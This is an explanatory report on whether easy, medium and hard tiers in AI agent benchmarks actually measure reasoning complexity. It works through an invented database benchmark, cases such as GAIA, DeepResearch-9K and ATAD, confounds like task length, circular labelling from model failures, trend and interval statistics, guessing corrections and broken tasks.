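# Difficulty tiers in agent benchmarks: how to test whether they measure reasoning complexity

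## Difficulty tiers and the claim made for them

An agent benchmark tests AI systems on tasks that take several actions, such as searching a database or repairing a program. The system is usually a large language model with software around it, and a checking procedure decides whether it completed each task. Many designers sort the tasks into difficulty tiers, such as easy, medium and hard, and report accuracy (the share of tasks solved) for each tier. Accuracy tends to fall from easier to harder tiers, and designers often take this as evidence that the harder tiers demand more reasoning. The strength of that evidence depends on how the designers formed the tiers and what else differs between the tiers.

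### What one run consists of

Benchmarks differ in how they define their parts. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) merges results from 30 agent benchmarks into one collection, so it needed common definitions. It defines an agent as a model, which produces text, together with a scaffold, the program that turns the text into actions, carries them out and returns the results. The scaffold counts as part of the agent because the same model can score quite differently under two scaffolds. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a codebase or a set of web pages. A task is an instruction plus a starting state of the environment, and a trial is one attempt by one agent at one task.

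In a trial, the agent acts by making a tool call, a query or a move, then reads the environment's response and acts again. Each such cycle is an interaction. The number of interactions varies widely. In *AgentCompass* (2026), a shared system for running agent evaluations, scientific reasoning tasks generally took about four and software engineering tasks frequently took tens. At the end of a trial, one or more verifiers check the result. A verifier may be an automatic test, a comparison with a stored answer, a second model acting as judge, or a person. Because a model's output varies between runs, engineers at the AI company Anthropic run several trials of each task.

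A scoring rule then turns the verifiers' results into a pass or a fail, and the choice of rule can greatly change the outcome. Under all-pass scoring, a trial succeeds only if every verifier passes it. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work in the *Messier* collection, uses this rule with 60,187 verifiers for 1,000 tasks, or about sixty per task. Krsteski and colleagues found that all-pass scoring can put task success near zero even when many individual checks pass. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the model, the scaffold, the set of tasks and the scoring rule.

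### Why designers add tiers

*Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, justifies its difficulty tiers on the grounds that an overall score can hide the conditions under which performance drops. Each task comes in three versions with the same objective. The easy version tests the core requirement, and the other two add information to remember, tighter precision, longer dependent sequences or some mixture of these.

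Tiers can also separate systems that have the same overall score. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 555 tasks in business software, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie at 81.26% overall. On the 148 hard tasks, Sonnet 5 ranks second of 16 systems with 79.05% and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks ninth with 74.32%, a difference of seven tasks. All 16 systems decline from easy to hard, by between 5 and 27 percentage points. A drop in accuracy is called monotone if accuracy falls at every step from an easier tier to a harder one. *CRM-Agent-Bench* presents the labels as its authors' own descriptions and uses the size of the drop only to indicate how much room for improvement a system has left.

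Other papers treat a drop in scores from easier to harder tiers as evidence that the tiers are well designed. *SmellBench* (2026), which tests agents on restructuring existing code, reports that every model's performance declines as the level rises, "demonstrating the rationality of the benchmark's difficulty design". In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), six models working without tools solved on average 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium ones and 15.5% of hard ones, which the paper describes as "confirming that the difficulty levels behave as intended". In *OmniSmartHome*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar ordering as validating something narrower, the challenge of working out which household device a speaker means.

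### Difficulty and reasoning complexity

In everyday speech, people use "hard" to mean both difficulty and reasoning complexity. Difficulty is how often a given set of solvers fails a task, so it changes when the solvers do. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's probability of failure. Reasoning complexity consists of the inferences a task requires, the dependencies between them and the alternatives to weigh, and it is the same whoever attempts the task.

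A task can be difficult without being complex to reason about. Suppose someone copies out a 200-digit number and gets each digit right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the copyist fails nearly two times in three. Yet the task takes almost no reasoning, because no digit depends on any other and the copyist has no options to weigh.

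The next term in the number puzzle 1, 11, 21, 1211 is 111221. Writing it down takes a second, but finding it takes one unfamiliar inference, that each term describes the term before it ("one 1", then "two 1s", then "one 2, one 1"). A newcomer will probably try and discard several arithmetical rules first. Someone who remembers the puzzle answers at once and finds it much easier, though the series calls for the same inference. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) makes the corresponding point that an agent may need little planning for a long sequence of actions if each next action is obvious, and may fail a short task because a value it needs is no longer in view.

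A difficulty tier that suits one kind of solver can misplace tasks for another. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, compares difficulty for people, estimated from the time a task takes, with difficulty for five models, based on their average partial scores. The two broadly agree on the longest tasks, with 76.3% of those that take people more than two hours also hard for the models. But of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11.1% are easy for the models and 44.4% are hard, which the paper attributes to the demands of seeing and operating the screen. These percentages look like ninths, so the group may be small.

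*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports a rare case in which researchers rated complexity separately from difficulty. In the larger of its two experiments, 220 people solved short visual puzzles by inferring a rule from examples. The experimenters had rated each rule's complexity from 1 to 3 by the number and type of its components. These ratings correlated with measured difficulty at r = 0.61, so they account for about 37% of the variation in difficulty between puzzles. A finer scale might have correlated more strongly, but in these puzzles, which researchers chose for their reasoning content, difficulty was an imperfect guide to the complexity of the rule.

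Agent benchmarks often use "complexity" to mean something easier to count. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), for example, uses it for the number of tools available and the number of turns a scenario requires. Claude Opus 4.5's score there falls from 82.3 at one turn to 51.2 at seven. Scenarios with more turns may require more inferences or only more copying of digits.

### Hops and counterfactual questions

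One way to raise a task's reasoning complexity is to add hops. A hop is one inference or lookup whose result the next one needs, and a multi-hop task chains hops together. "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" has two hops, from the building to its architect, Jørn Utzon, and from Utzon to his birthplace, Copenhagen. A solver who does not know the architect must finish the first search before starting the second.

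Designers of these tasks have to guard against shortcuts, which are ways to reach the right answer without the intended reasoning. For example, a single web page might name both the opera house and its architect's birthplace. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026), a set of web-research tasks, has three levels. The second consists of chains from A to B to C, and the construction procedure checks that no single source contains more than two consecutive links.

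Another way is to ask a counterfactual question, which is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, suppose Maria reached the platform at 9:05 and missed the 9:00 train. Would she have caught it if it had left ten minutes late? The solver has to change the departure time, keep Maria's arrival time fixed, and work out the consequence.

An early comparison gives only slight support to the idea that such questions are harder for models. For *Possible Stories* (2022), a reading-comprehension benchmark, annotators examined 30 questions on which models did as well as people and 30 on which models trailed by more than 60 percentage points. Counterfactual reasoning was involved in 20 of the first group and 23 of the second.

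### The inference and its premises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, which studies properties, such as personality traits, that cannot be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to AI, where researchers often report a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself.

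*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. In a benchmark with tiers, the monotone drop in scores from easier to harder tiers is an obvious candidate for evidence that the tiers measure reasoning, since the designers already have the numbers.

1. The designers built the tiers so that each harder tier needs more reasoning than the one before.
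2. Accuracy falls at every step from an easier tier to a harder one.
3. Nothing else that lowers accuracy changes with the tier.
4. Therefore the drop measures reasoning complexity.

Papers usually report the second premise, which takes only a table of accuracies, but the argument depends most on the third. A teacher might print the hardest algebra on the last page of an exam that half the class cannot finish. Marks will fall from page to page, and the later algebra really is harder, so the first two premises are true. But the teacher cannot work out from the marks how much of the fall is due to harder algebra and how much to lack of time.

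Time is a confound in that exam, meaning that it changes along with the property of interest and could produce the same result. To avoid confounds, Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon", and list strict output formats and complicated instructions among the extra demands that can distort a score. Tiers are prone to confounds because the simplest way to make a task harder is to make several things about it harder at once. A harder version of a task in *Mind2Act World* may require finer movements as well as longer sequences. If harder tasks have more verifiers and an agent must pass all of them, accuracy can fall for that reason too.

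Task length is the first confound to check for in agent benchmarks. In *DeskCraft* (2026), which tests agents on professional desktop software, the model Kimi-K2.6 took an average of 30.8 steps per task at the first level, 48.8 at the second and 77.7 at the third. Its success rate fell from 41.0% at the second level to 21.6% at the third. Some of the extra steps may come from the agent getting lost, so the averages don't measure how many steps the tasks need. But they do show that any increase in reasoning demand across the levels comes with an increase in steps taken. *Multi²* (2026) sorts tasks into easy, medium and hard by the average number of steps the researchers' own agent took, so its tiers cannot separate reasoning demand from length.

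Run length may not explain every drop in score. *AgentCompass* found that the relation between run length and score varies by benchmark, so a designer has to check it for each one.

### A running example

To make the checks easier to follow, this report uses an invented benchmark with invented figures. In it, a company keeps its records in linked tables, and the agent has one search tool, which returns a single record per query. Each tier has 100 tasks. One model attempts each task once, and one verifier compares its submitted answer with a stored answer.

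An easy task takes a single lookup, such as finding which warehouse shipped order 1182. The agent queries the order and submits the answer. A medium task takes a chain of lookups, such as finding the phone extension of the manager of the warehouse that shipped that order. The agent looks up the order, then the warehouse, then the manager, and submits the extension.

In a hard task, the agent has to answer a counterfactual question by following a chain of records. For example, order 1182 arrived late, and the agent must determine whether it would have arrived on time if the warehouse nearest the customer had dispatched it on the same day. The order record gives the customer, the dispatch date and the promised date. The agent has to find the customer's region, the nearest warehouse, that warehouse's carrier, the carrier's route to the region and the travel time on that route. After reading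 six records, it calculates the new arrival date, compares it with the promised date and submits its answer.

A task's required length is the fewest interactions an agent needs to solve it, including the submission. All tasks in a tier have the same required length.

| Tier | Kind of task | Required length | Tasks solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Single lookup | 2 | 81 |
| Medium | Chain of lookups | 4 | 66 |
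| Hard | Counterfactual question over a chain | 7 | 48 |

Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points and then by 18. The first premise also looks sound, since a chain has more dependent steps than a single lookup, and the counterfactual question adds a changed fact to carry through. But the third premise would still need a defense. The required number of interactions more than triples from the easy tier to the hard tier, and each one adds another chance of a mistake.

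## How tasks are assigned to tiers, and when the assignment guarantees the result

A drop in accuracy from each tier to the next is evidence about the tiers only if the results could have come out differently. Designers usually assign tasks to tiers by setting a parameter while building the task, counting the steps and tools a human annotator used, measuring how long people take or how often they succeed, or recording which tasks models fail. Under the first three methods, a model can still do equally well in every tier, but when the labels are based on model failures, the drop may follow from the labelling alone.

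### Construction parameters

To use a construction parameter, the designer picks a feature of the tasks and increases it with each tier. The feature might be the number of hops, the number of decoys (wrong records that resemble the right one) or the size of the space the agent has to search. The running benchmark uses this method, since its designers chose single lookups, chains and counterfactual questions before any model ran. This method did not prevent the model from solving 81 tasks in all three tiers.

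Accuracy sometimes drops much less than expected as the assigned level rises. *mSCoRe* (2025), a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning, raises its complexity level by adding context and reasoning steps. On the general English questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 80.5% at level 0 to 70.0% at level 1, then changed little (72.5, 71.5, 72.0, 70.0 and 68.0% at levels 2 to 6). By contrast, o1 declined at every step from level 2 to level 6. The paper suggests that the multiple-choice format may limit how hard the questions can get. The designers could not have predicted these results from the labels, so the results were a real test of the labels.

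### Several parameters at once: DeepResearch-9K

A drop across constructed tiers is hard to interpret if the designer raised several parameters together. *DeepResearch-9K* has 3,000 web-research questions at each of three levels, and several things change from level to level:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations to follow | Attributes of one entity | Chain from A to B to C | Chain of five or six entities |
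| Disguise of names, dates and places | Light, such as "the capital of China" for Beijing | One or two key entities | All of them, in one dense paragraph |
| Searches the designers intended | 1 to 2 | More than one | At least 15 |
| Searches the tested model made, on average | 4.30 | 10.74 | 20.23 |
| Accuracy of that model | 72.47% | 71.33% | 23.73% |

A chain of six entities has only five links, so a target of 15 searches means at least three per link. Much of the searching must go into working out what the disguised clues refer to.

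The tested model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, made more than twice as many searches at Level 2 as at Level 1, but its score fell by only about one percentage point. At Level 3 it fell by another 48 points. The longer chain, the additional searches, the missing names or the convoluted sentences could explain that drop. Separating these causes would require questions with a long chain and plain names, or a short chain and heavily obscured clues, and the three levels include neither. The paper treats the rising number of searches as validating how it constructed the levels. The rise confirms that the model searched more on questions written to need more searching, but longer reasoning chains and vaguer clues would both increase searching.

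Disguising the clues can also introduce mistakes. The paper's sample Level 3 question asks for a library that holds part of a famous biblical manuscript, in "a city that was once divided during the Cold War". The stored answer is Leipzig University Library. Leipzig was in East Germany but was never divided, and the clue fits Berlin better. An agent that checked this clue would have a reason to reject the stored answer.

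### Annotators' counts of steps and tools

The best-known tiers based on annotators' counts are those of GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023). The person who wrote each question recorded the steps and tools they used to answer it. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions have no upper limit on steps or tools. The sample Level 1 question asks for the enrolment figure of a clinical trial listed on a government website. The sample Level 3 question requires the solver to identify an astronaut in a NASA photograph, find the group that astronaut belonged to, and work out which member spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes.

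These counts describe one person's route to the answer. GPT-4 without tools solved some questions that the annotators had browsed the web to answer, mostly because it had memorised the intermediate facts. Assigning levels also involves judgement, since a question with fewer than ten steps could go into Level 3 if it needed complex web navigation.

In 2023, GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins scored no more than 30% on Level 1 and 0% on Level 3, while people scored 92% overall. Mialon and colleagues wrote that the correlation between level and model performance strengthened the validity of the levels. They had defined the levels by the steps and tools people needed, so the correlation was not guaranteed, and it supports the levels as a guide to difficulty. It is weaker evidence that the levels measure reasoning, since the designers wanted questions that were "conceptually simple although potentially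 tedious for humans" and did not set out to require more reasoning at higher levels.

The official *GAIA Leaderboard* describes the levels differently, calling Level 1 "breakable by very good LLMs" and associating Level 3 with a strong jump in model capabilities. If the designers had used model results to sort questions by that description, they would have learned nothing new from the drop in scores.

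Agents have since closed most of the gap between the levels. In June 2026, CustomGPT.ai announced that its agent had scored 93.36% on the private test questions and 89.80% on the Level 3 questions among them (*CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness*, 2026). The annotators' step counts haven't changed since 2023, but they now make little difference to whether the best agent succeeds.

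Results on GAIA's public questions show how much the drop depends on the agent and on details of the questions. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) ran the same research agent with several models. In *Agent Behavior as Code*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the original questions and then on slightly modified versions.

| Agent and questions | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
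|---|---|---|---|
| *From Inertia to Objectivity*, with NIS-8B | 83.9 | 64.0 | 26.9 |
| *From Inertia to Objectivity*, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.9 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Qi and colleagues, original questions | 86.8 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| Qi and colleagues, modified questions | 62.0 | 58.3 | 57.8 |

NIS-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are almost level on the easiest questions. At Level 2, NIS-8B has lost 20 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about one.

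On the modified questions, scores barely drop from Level 1 to Level 3, because Level 1 lost 25 points compared with the original questions and Level 3 lost none. Qi and colleagues took the new answers from another AI system, with some human checking, so some stored answers may be wrong. But errors equally common at every level would have lowered all three scores in proportion and left Level 1 well ahead. The uneven loss may be because models learned some of the easier original questions in training, since those questions and their answers have been public since 2023. The small edits to the questions changed the drop between levels far more than they probably changed the number of steps.

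Counts can also omit what most affects difficulty. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases difficulty on the number of files, media types and reasoning steps that a question about someone's personal files involves. ChatGPT's agent mode answered 90.3% of factual questions about a legal executive's files but 31.2% of those about a student's. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly the files are organised and how easily an agent can confuse the people and things in them.

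### Human time and success

Designers can also sort tasks by how well people do on them. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, each person had three attempts at a puzzle. A puzzle scored 1 if the person solved it on the first attempt and 4 if all three attempts failed, and the average over 75 puzzles was 1.62. A designer could divide puzzles into tiers by these scores.

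Tiers based on human completion time would not guarantee a drop in model performance, since tasks that people finish quickly can be hard for models, as in *OSWorld 2.0*. If performance does drop, models and people tend to find the same tasks hard, so human time may predict model failure. But people can be slow because a document is long or an interface is awkward, not only because a task requires a lot of reasoning. GAIA's questions took people about 6 to 17 minutes, although its designers considered all of them conceptually simple.

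The puzzle researchers avoided circularity by rating complexity separately from people's performance. If they had instead put the puzzles people failed into a hard tier, the sorting would have guaranteed that the same people had low accuracy on it.

### Model failures and circular validation

That kind of repetition can easily happen with models. In the example benchmark, the model solved 195 of the 300 tasks. If the designers had labelled the solved tasks easy and the 105 failed tasks hard, accuracy would be 100% on the easy tier and 0% on the hard tier, whatever the tasks were about.

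Running the model again would partly solve this problem. If every task had the same 65% chance of success, the model would score about 65% in both tiers on the second run. If the drop between tiers persisted, the designers would know that some tasks are reliably harder for this model, but not why.

Labels based on failures are useful for studying something other than failure. *SHAPE* (2026) sorted 100 mathematics problems into five groups by a small model's results over ten attempts, then compared the length of trained models' answers across the groups. Sorting the problems this way did not guarantee that answer length would be related to the labels.

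ATAD, a benchmark protocol by Yoa and colleagues, uses a model's failures both to create difficulty tiers and to confirm them. Three language models produce questions about anomalies in text, such as a sentence that does not belong in a passage. A teacher model writes a question, an orchestrator model checks that it is clear and fair, and a student model tries to answer it. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version, which the orchestrator also checks. The cycle continues until the student fails or the protocol reaches its limit on rounds. The successive versions form tiers called Easy, Hard, Extreme and Impossible. In one example, the easy version inserts a sentence about photosynthesis into a passage about conflicting beliefs. The harder version inserts one about social conformity, which is also off topic but still within psychology.

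Yoa and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the probability that the student fails it, given that the orchestrator has accepted it. For a whole tier they estimate it as:

Difficulty = 1 − Accuracy

They then report that accuracy falls from Easy to Impossible and conclude that the trend "directly validates our formal definition of difficulty". But the trend can't validate the definition, because the definition equates lower accuracy with greater difficulty and would have fitted just as well if accuracy had risen.

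The selection of questions also constrains the student's results. The analysis includes only series of questions that reached the Impossible tier, and a series moves up a tier only when the student solves the current version. The student therefore solved every Easy, Hard and Extreme question in the analysis during generation, so its accuracy in the Impossible tier could only be equal or lower.

### What ATAD shows about other models

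ATAD's published accuracies are averages over models from four families, most of which took no part in writing the questions. Yoa and colleagues generated the questions in three ways:

| Models that generated the questions | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Extreme (%) | Impossible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in all three roles | 83.94 | 83.33 | 80.71 | 70.94 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash in all three roles | 81.67 | 76.98 | 74.44 | 60.32 |
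| Claude-4-Sonnet as teacher, Gemini-2.0-Flash as student, GPT-4o as orchestrator | 80.54 | 74.31 | 70.26 | 67.90 |

The drop is monotone each time. These averages include the student models, but a separate comparison of first and final versions gives figures for each model. On the questions that GPT-4o generated, GPT-4o itself fell from 94.29% to 72.43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no role in making them, fell from 91.71% to 72.86%, and LLaMA-3.3-70B from 93.43% to 72.43%. All 12 models did worse on the final versions of all four question sets, by about 28 points on average. (The paper's text gives 37.3 points, but its table does not support that figure.)

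This is a real finding, because choosing questions that GPT-4o fails does not guarantee that Claude will fail them too. Yoa and colleagues argue that if the protocol had merely exploited a peculiar weakness of the student, other models would have answered the questions easily. The results count against that explanation. But they also conclude that the difficulty reflects general demands on reasoning, and to support that conclusion they would have to rule out weaknesses that language models share.

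Anything that makes a question hard for most models, such as obscure knowledge or ambiguity, will carry over from one model to another. One of the paper's "extreme" questions contains the false statement that Albert Camus based his philosophy of the absurd on quantum mechanics, and spotting the error depends partly on knowing about Camus. The paper also describes an ambiguous question, which the orchestrator rejected because two of the answer options were arguably correct. When the researchers gave it to three models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both got it wrong.

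The orchestrator is meant to remove flawed questions, and it seems to catch many of them. Acting as a reviewer, GPT-4o approved 38.14% of the questions written without an orchestrator and 87.14% of those written with one, so about one in eight still failed its review after filtering. Four models scored between 4 and 8 points lower on the unfiltered questions, which suggests that flawed questions can lower accuracy across model families. The paper warns that a teacher trying to make a question harder may make it ambiguous instead. If that happens more often in the upper tiers, part of the monotone drop in accuracy comes from worse questions.

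### Filtering by pilot results

Designers who assign tiers by construction can still introduce some circularity if they run a pilot and discard the tasks that turn out too easy. Suppose two tiers have 100 tasks each. In each tier, a model always solves 50 tasks and has a 40% chance of solving each of the others, so its expected accuracy is 70%. The designers pilot only the tier labelled hard and discard the roughly 70 tasks the model solves. The remaining 30 or so all come from the tasks it had a 40% chance of solving. On a new run, the model solves about 40% of them, compared with 70% of the easy tier, even though the two tiers began with the same mix of tasks.

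A different model will show a smaller drop, or none, depending on how hard the same tasks are for it. So this method is less circular than labelling tasks by failure, but the circularity is easier to miss because the tier labels still refer to hops or decoys.

*DeepResearch-9K* includes a filtered subset of this sort, made up of the 3,974 questions that Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B got wrong, so that model's recorded accuracy on it is zero by construction. DeepSeek V3 scored 20.18% on 1,774 of these questions, and the best of several small models the researchers had trained scored 22.50%. These scores come from a set that excludes every question one capable agent answered correctly, but the paper takes them as confirming that the dataset tests the limits of current agents. Such a filter also keeps questions whose stored answers are wrong, because a model that answers one of them correctly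 is marked as having failed.

Designers can limit the problem by piloting with models they will not test later and applying the same filter to every tier. They can also keep an unfiltered sample from each tier and check whether the drop appears there too.

### What to fix before any run

Before running a model, designers should write down what demand each tier adds, what they will hold constant, and what result would count against the tiers. For the running benchmark, the record might look like this:

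| | Easy to medium | Medium to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Demand added | Each lookup needs the result of the one before | The agent must change one fact and work out the consequence |
| Held constant | Search tool, verifier, one attempt per task | Search tool, verifier, one attempt per task |
| Not held constant | Required length, from 2 to 4 | Required length, from 4 to 7 |
| Result that would count against the tier | Agents solve chains no less often than the same number of unrelated lookups | Agents solve counterfactual questions no less often than factual questions over the same records |

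The third row shows a weakness in the design early enough for the designers to address it. The designers would also need to write new comparison tasks to get the results in the last row.

The number of attempts belongs on the list because it is easy to overlook. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) corrects a company's earlier GAIA score from 77.6% to 75.2%, the score with one attempt per question. The earlier figure had combined single attempts with the best of several attempts across the levels. Allowing extra attempts in only some tiers can create or hide a drop in scores between tiers.

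Designers who cannot hold a feature constant can still measure it for each task. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) separately measures how widely the evidence is scattered and how deep the reasoning goes in questions about long texts. On questions high on both measures, models scored 8.0 points below their average for the same task. When the evidence was widely scattered, models scored 6.7 points lower on questions with deep reasoning than on those with shallow reasoning. Without one of the datasets, SciTrek, that difference shrank to 0.8 points. A single scale from easy to hard would have hidden how much of the apparent effect of reasoning depth came from one dataset.

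## Testing whether accuracy really falls from tier to tier

Once designers have assigned the tiers without using the tested models' results, they can check whether accuracy falls from tier to tier by more than chance would produce. A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its designers could have written, and a different 100 tasks from each tier would give somewhat different scores. Accuracy can therefore drop from one tier to the next even when the two are equally hard.

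### A trend test on the running benchmark

The Cochran–Armitage test checks whether a success rate tends to rise or fall across ordered groups. In the running example, each tier has 100 tasks, and the model solved 81 easy, 66 medium and 48 hard ones, or 65% overall. If the tiers were equally hard, it would have solved about 65 tasks in each.

The test gives the easy, medium and hard tiers the scores −1, 0 and 1. It multiplies each tier's surplus or shortfall by its score and adds up the results:

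(−1)(81 − 65) + (0)(66 − 65) + (1)(48 − 65) = −33

The next step is to compare −33 with the variation expected by chance. With tiers of equal size, the variance is 0.65 × 0.35 × (100 + 100) = 45.5, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 6.75. Tiers of unequal size need a small correction, which statistical software applies. The z-score is −33 / 6.75, or about −4.9. If the tiers were equally hard, a value this far from zero in either direction would occur in about one in a million benchmarks.

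### Whether each step is real

A trend can be significant even if accuracy doesn't fall at every step. Suppose the model had solved 75 easy, 80 medium and 50 hard tasks. The test would give z of about −3.8, which is still very unlikely to arise by chance. The large drop from medium to hard would produce the trend even though the model did better on medium tasks than on easy ones.

Designers who claim a monotone drop therefore need to test each gap between neighbouring tiers. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and each tier has n tasks, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is:

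(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. The table compares the running benchmark with a smaller version that has the same accuracies.

| | 100 tasks per tier | 30 tasks per tier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to medium, in points | 15 ± 12 | 15 ± 22 |
| Medium to hard, in points | 18 ± 13 | 18 ± 25 |
| Trend test, z | −4.9 | −2.7 |

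With 100 tasks per tier, both intervals lie above zero. With 30 tasks per tier, the trend is still significant, but either gap could be zero or even a small rise in accuracy. The designers could then say that accuracy tends to fall across the tiers, but not between which tiers it falls.

Even 100 tasks per tier is a little low for gaps of this size. If the true accuracies were 81% and 66%, a new benchmark with 100 tasks per tier would have about a two-in-three chance of producing a significant gap. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 130 tasks per tier.

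Benchmark papers rarely report calculations like these. Bean and colleagues reviewed conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In their checklist, they ask designers to justify their sample size and report the uncertainty of every main score.

The order of three accuracies is weak evidence without a statistical test. If the tiers are equally hard, each of the six possible orders is about equally likely, so the accuracies will fall in the predicted order by chance about one time in six.

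### Many models, one set of tasks

Papers often test many models and report that accuracy falls from tier to tier for all of them. The models all attempt the same tasks, so their results are not independent. If a few tasks in the hard tier happen to involve a table with a misleading column name, every model may fail them. If ten models did give independent results, the chance that three equally hard tiers would come out in the predicted order all ten times would be (1/6)^10, or about one in 60 million. But if all ten passed and failed exactly the same tasks, they would provide no more evidence about the tiers than one model.

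Real models' mistakes overlap a good deal. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve had the same result on 148 of them (36.5%). The best model scored 89.66% under strict scoring. If all twelve had been that accurate and had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on only about 27% of the questions.

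All 16 systems in *CRM-Agent-Bench* do worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the drop is unlikely to be a quirk of one system. But the number of tasks limits how precisely anyone can estimate the drop. Claude Sonnet 5 has the smallest, at 5.4 points. With 199 easy and 148 hard tasks, the 95% interval is roughly plus or minus 8 points, so this system's results alone would not show that the hard tasks are harder.

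One way to test many models together is to shuffle the tier labels. The analyst randomly reassigns the labels among tasks, keeping each task's results for all the models together, and recalculates the average drop in accuracy between tiers. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often random labels produce a drop at least as large as the real one. Keeping each task's results together prevents the test from treating every model's failure on one badly worded task as independent evidence.

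Repeated attempts raise a similar issue. In *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each model wrote ten programs for each programming problem. The repeats give a better estimate of how often a model solves a particular problem, but they do not add problems to the tier.

Tasks can also depend on one another. Pall's 406 questions come from 34 documents, one of which supplied 63 questions, so one confusing document could affect many results. In the running benchmark, one faulty warehouse record could spoil every task that uses the warehouse. Analysts can allow for this by shuffling or resampling whole groups of related tasks.

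### Guessing

A statistically reliable drop can still come from how the benchmark scores its tasks. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions. It works out the answer to 40% of them and guesses the rest, getting half of its guesses right. Its score is 40% + 30% = 70%. The usual correction recovers the 40%:

corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

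Guessing shrinks the accuracy gaps between tiers that share an answer format, and it can hide a drop or create one when the formats differ. Suppose the running benchmark's hard tasks were yes-or-no questions and the model got 70% of them right. Raw accuracy would rise from 66% on medium tasks, where guessing is nearly useless, to 70% on hard ones. After correcting for guessing, accuracy on the hard tasks would be only 40%.

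Guessing can create a drop in accuracy between tiers. Suppose an agent can work out 40% of the answers in each of two tiers and guesses the rest. If questions have two options in the easy tier and four in the hard tier, the agent will score 70% on the easy tier and 55% on the hard one, a 15-point drop that comes entirely from the number of options.

The problem affects the running benchmark, whose sample hard question asks whether an order would have arrived on time. If the agent only had to submit yes or no, 48% accuracy would be no better than tossing a coin. The agent therefore also has to submit the new arrival date, and the verifier has to check it.

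Bean and colleagues found that 40.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used multiple choice for at least some tasks. The correction for guessing is only approximate, because an agent may rule out some options before guessing or favour yes over no. Asking for an answer that is hard to guess avoids the problem.

But free answers can be scored too strictly. In Pall's benchmark, a model that writes "19,000 crore" when the stored answer is "Rs. 19,000 crore" can be marked wrong even though it calculated correctly. (A crore is ten million.) DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict text matching, but a second model used as a judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that strict matching had rejected. If a harder tier has more questions that require calculated amounts, strict matching can lower its score even when models make no more reasoning errors.

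### Broken tasks

A task is broken if its instructions, environment or verifier prevents a correct solution from passing. Broken tasks can produce a drop even when the remaining tasks are equally hard in both tiers. Suppose the model would solve 66% of sound tasks in both the medium and hard tiers, but 27% of the hard tasks are impossible to pass. Its accuracy on the hard tier will be:

0.73 × 0.66 = 0.48

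That is exactly the hard-tier accuracy in the running benchmark, with no added reasoning.

Broken tasks can make the drop in accuracy look larger than it is, because harder tasks often have more parts that can go wrong. In the running benchmark, an easy task uses one record, a medium task three and a hard task six. Suppose one record in twenty has changed since the designers stored the answers, and any changed record makes an answer wrong. Then 5% of easy tasks, 14% of medium tasks and 26% of hard tasks would be broken. The model's accuracy on the sound tasks would be about 85%, 77% and 65%, and the gaps between tiers would shrink from 15 and 18 points to about 8 and 12.

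These rates of broken tasks are realistic. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. Engineers audited the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation that the description does not mention | 35.5% |
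| Tests check for functions that the description does not ask for | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer who fixes the fault but gives the function another name will fail the tests.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems the engineers selected, which were ones that o3 often failed. The flawed problems they found make up about 16% of all 500, and the 362 they didn't select may contain more. But the figure does show that if a designer built a hard tier from problems that models tend to fail, most of the problems in it would be flawed.

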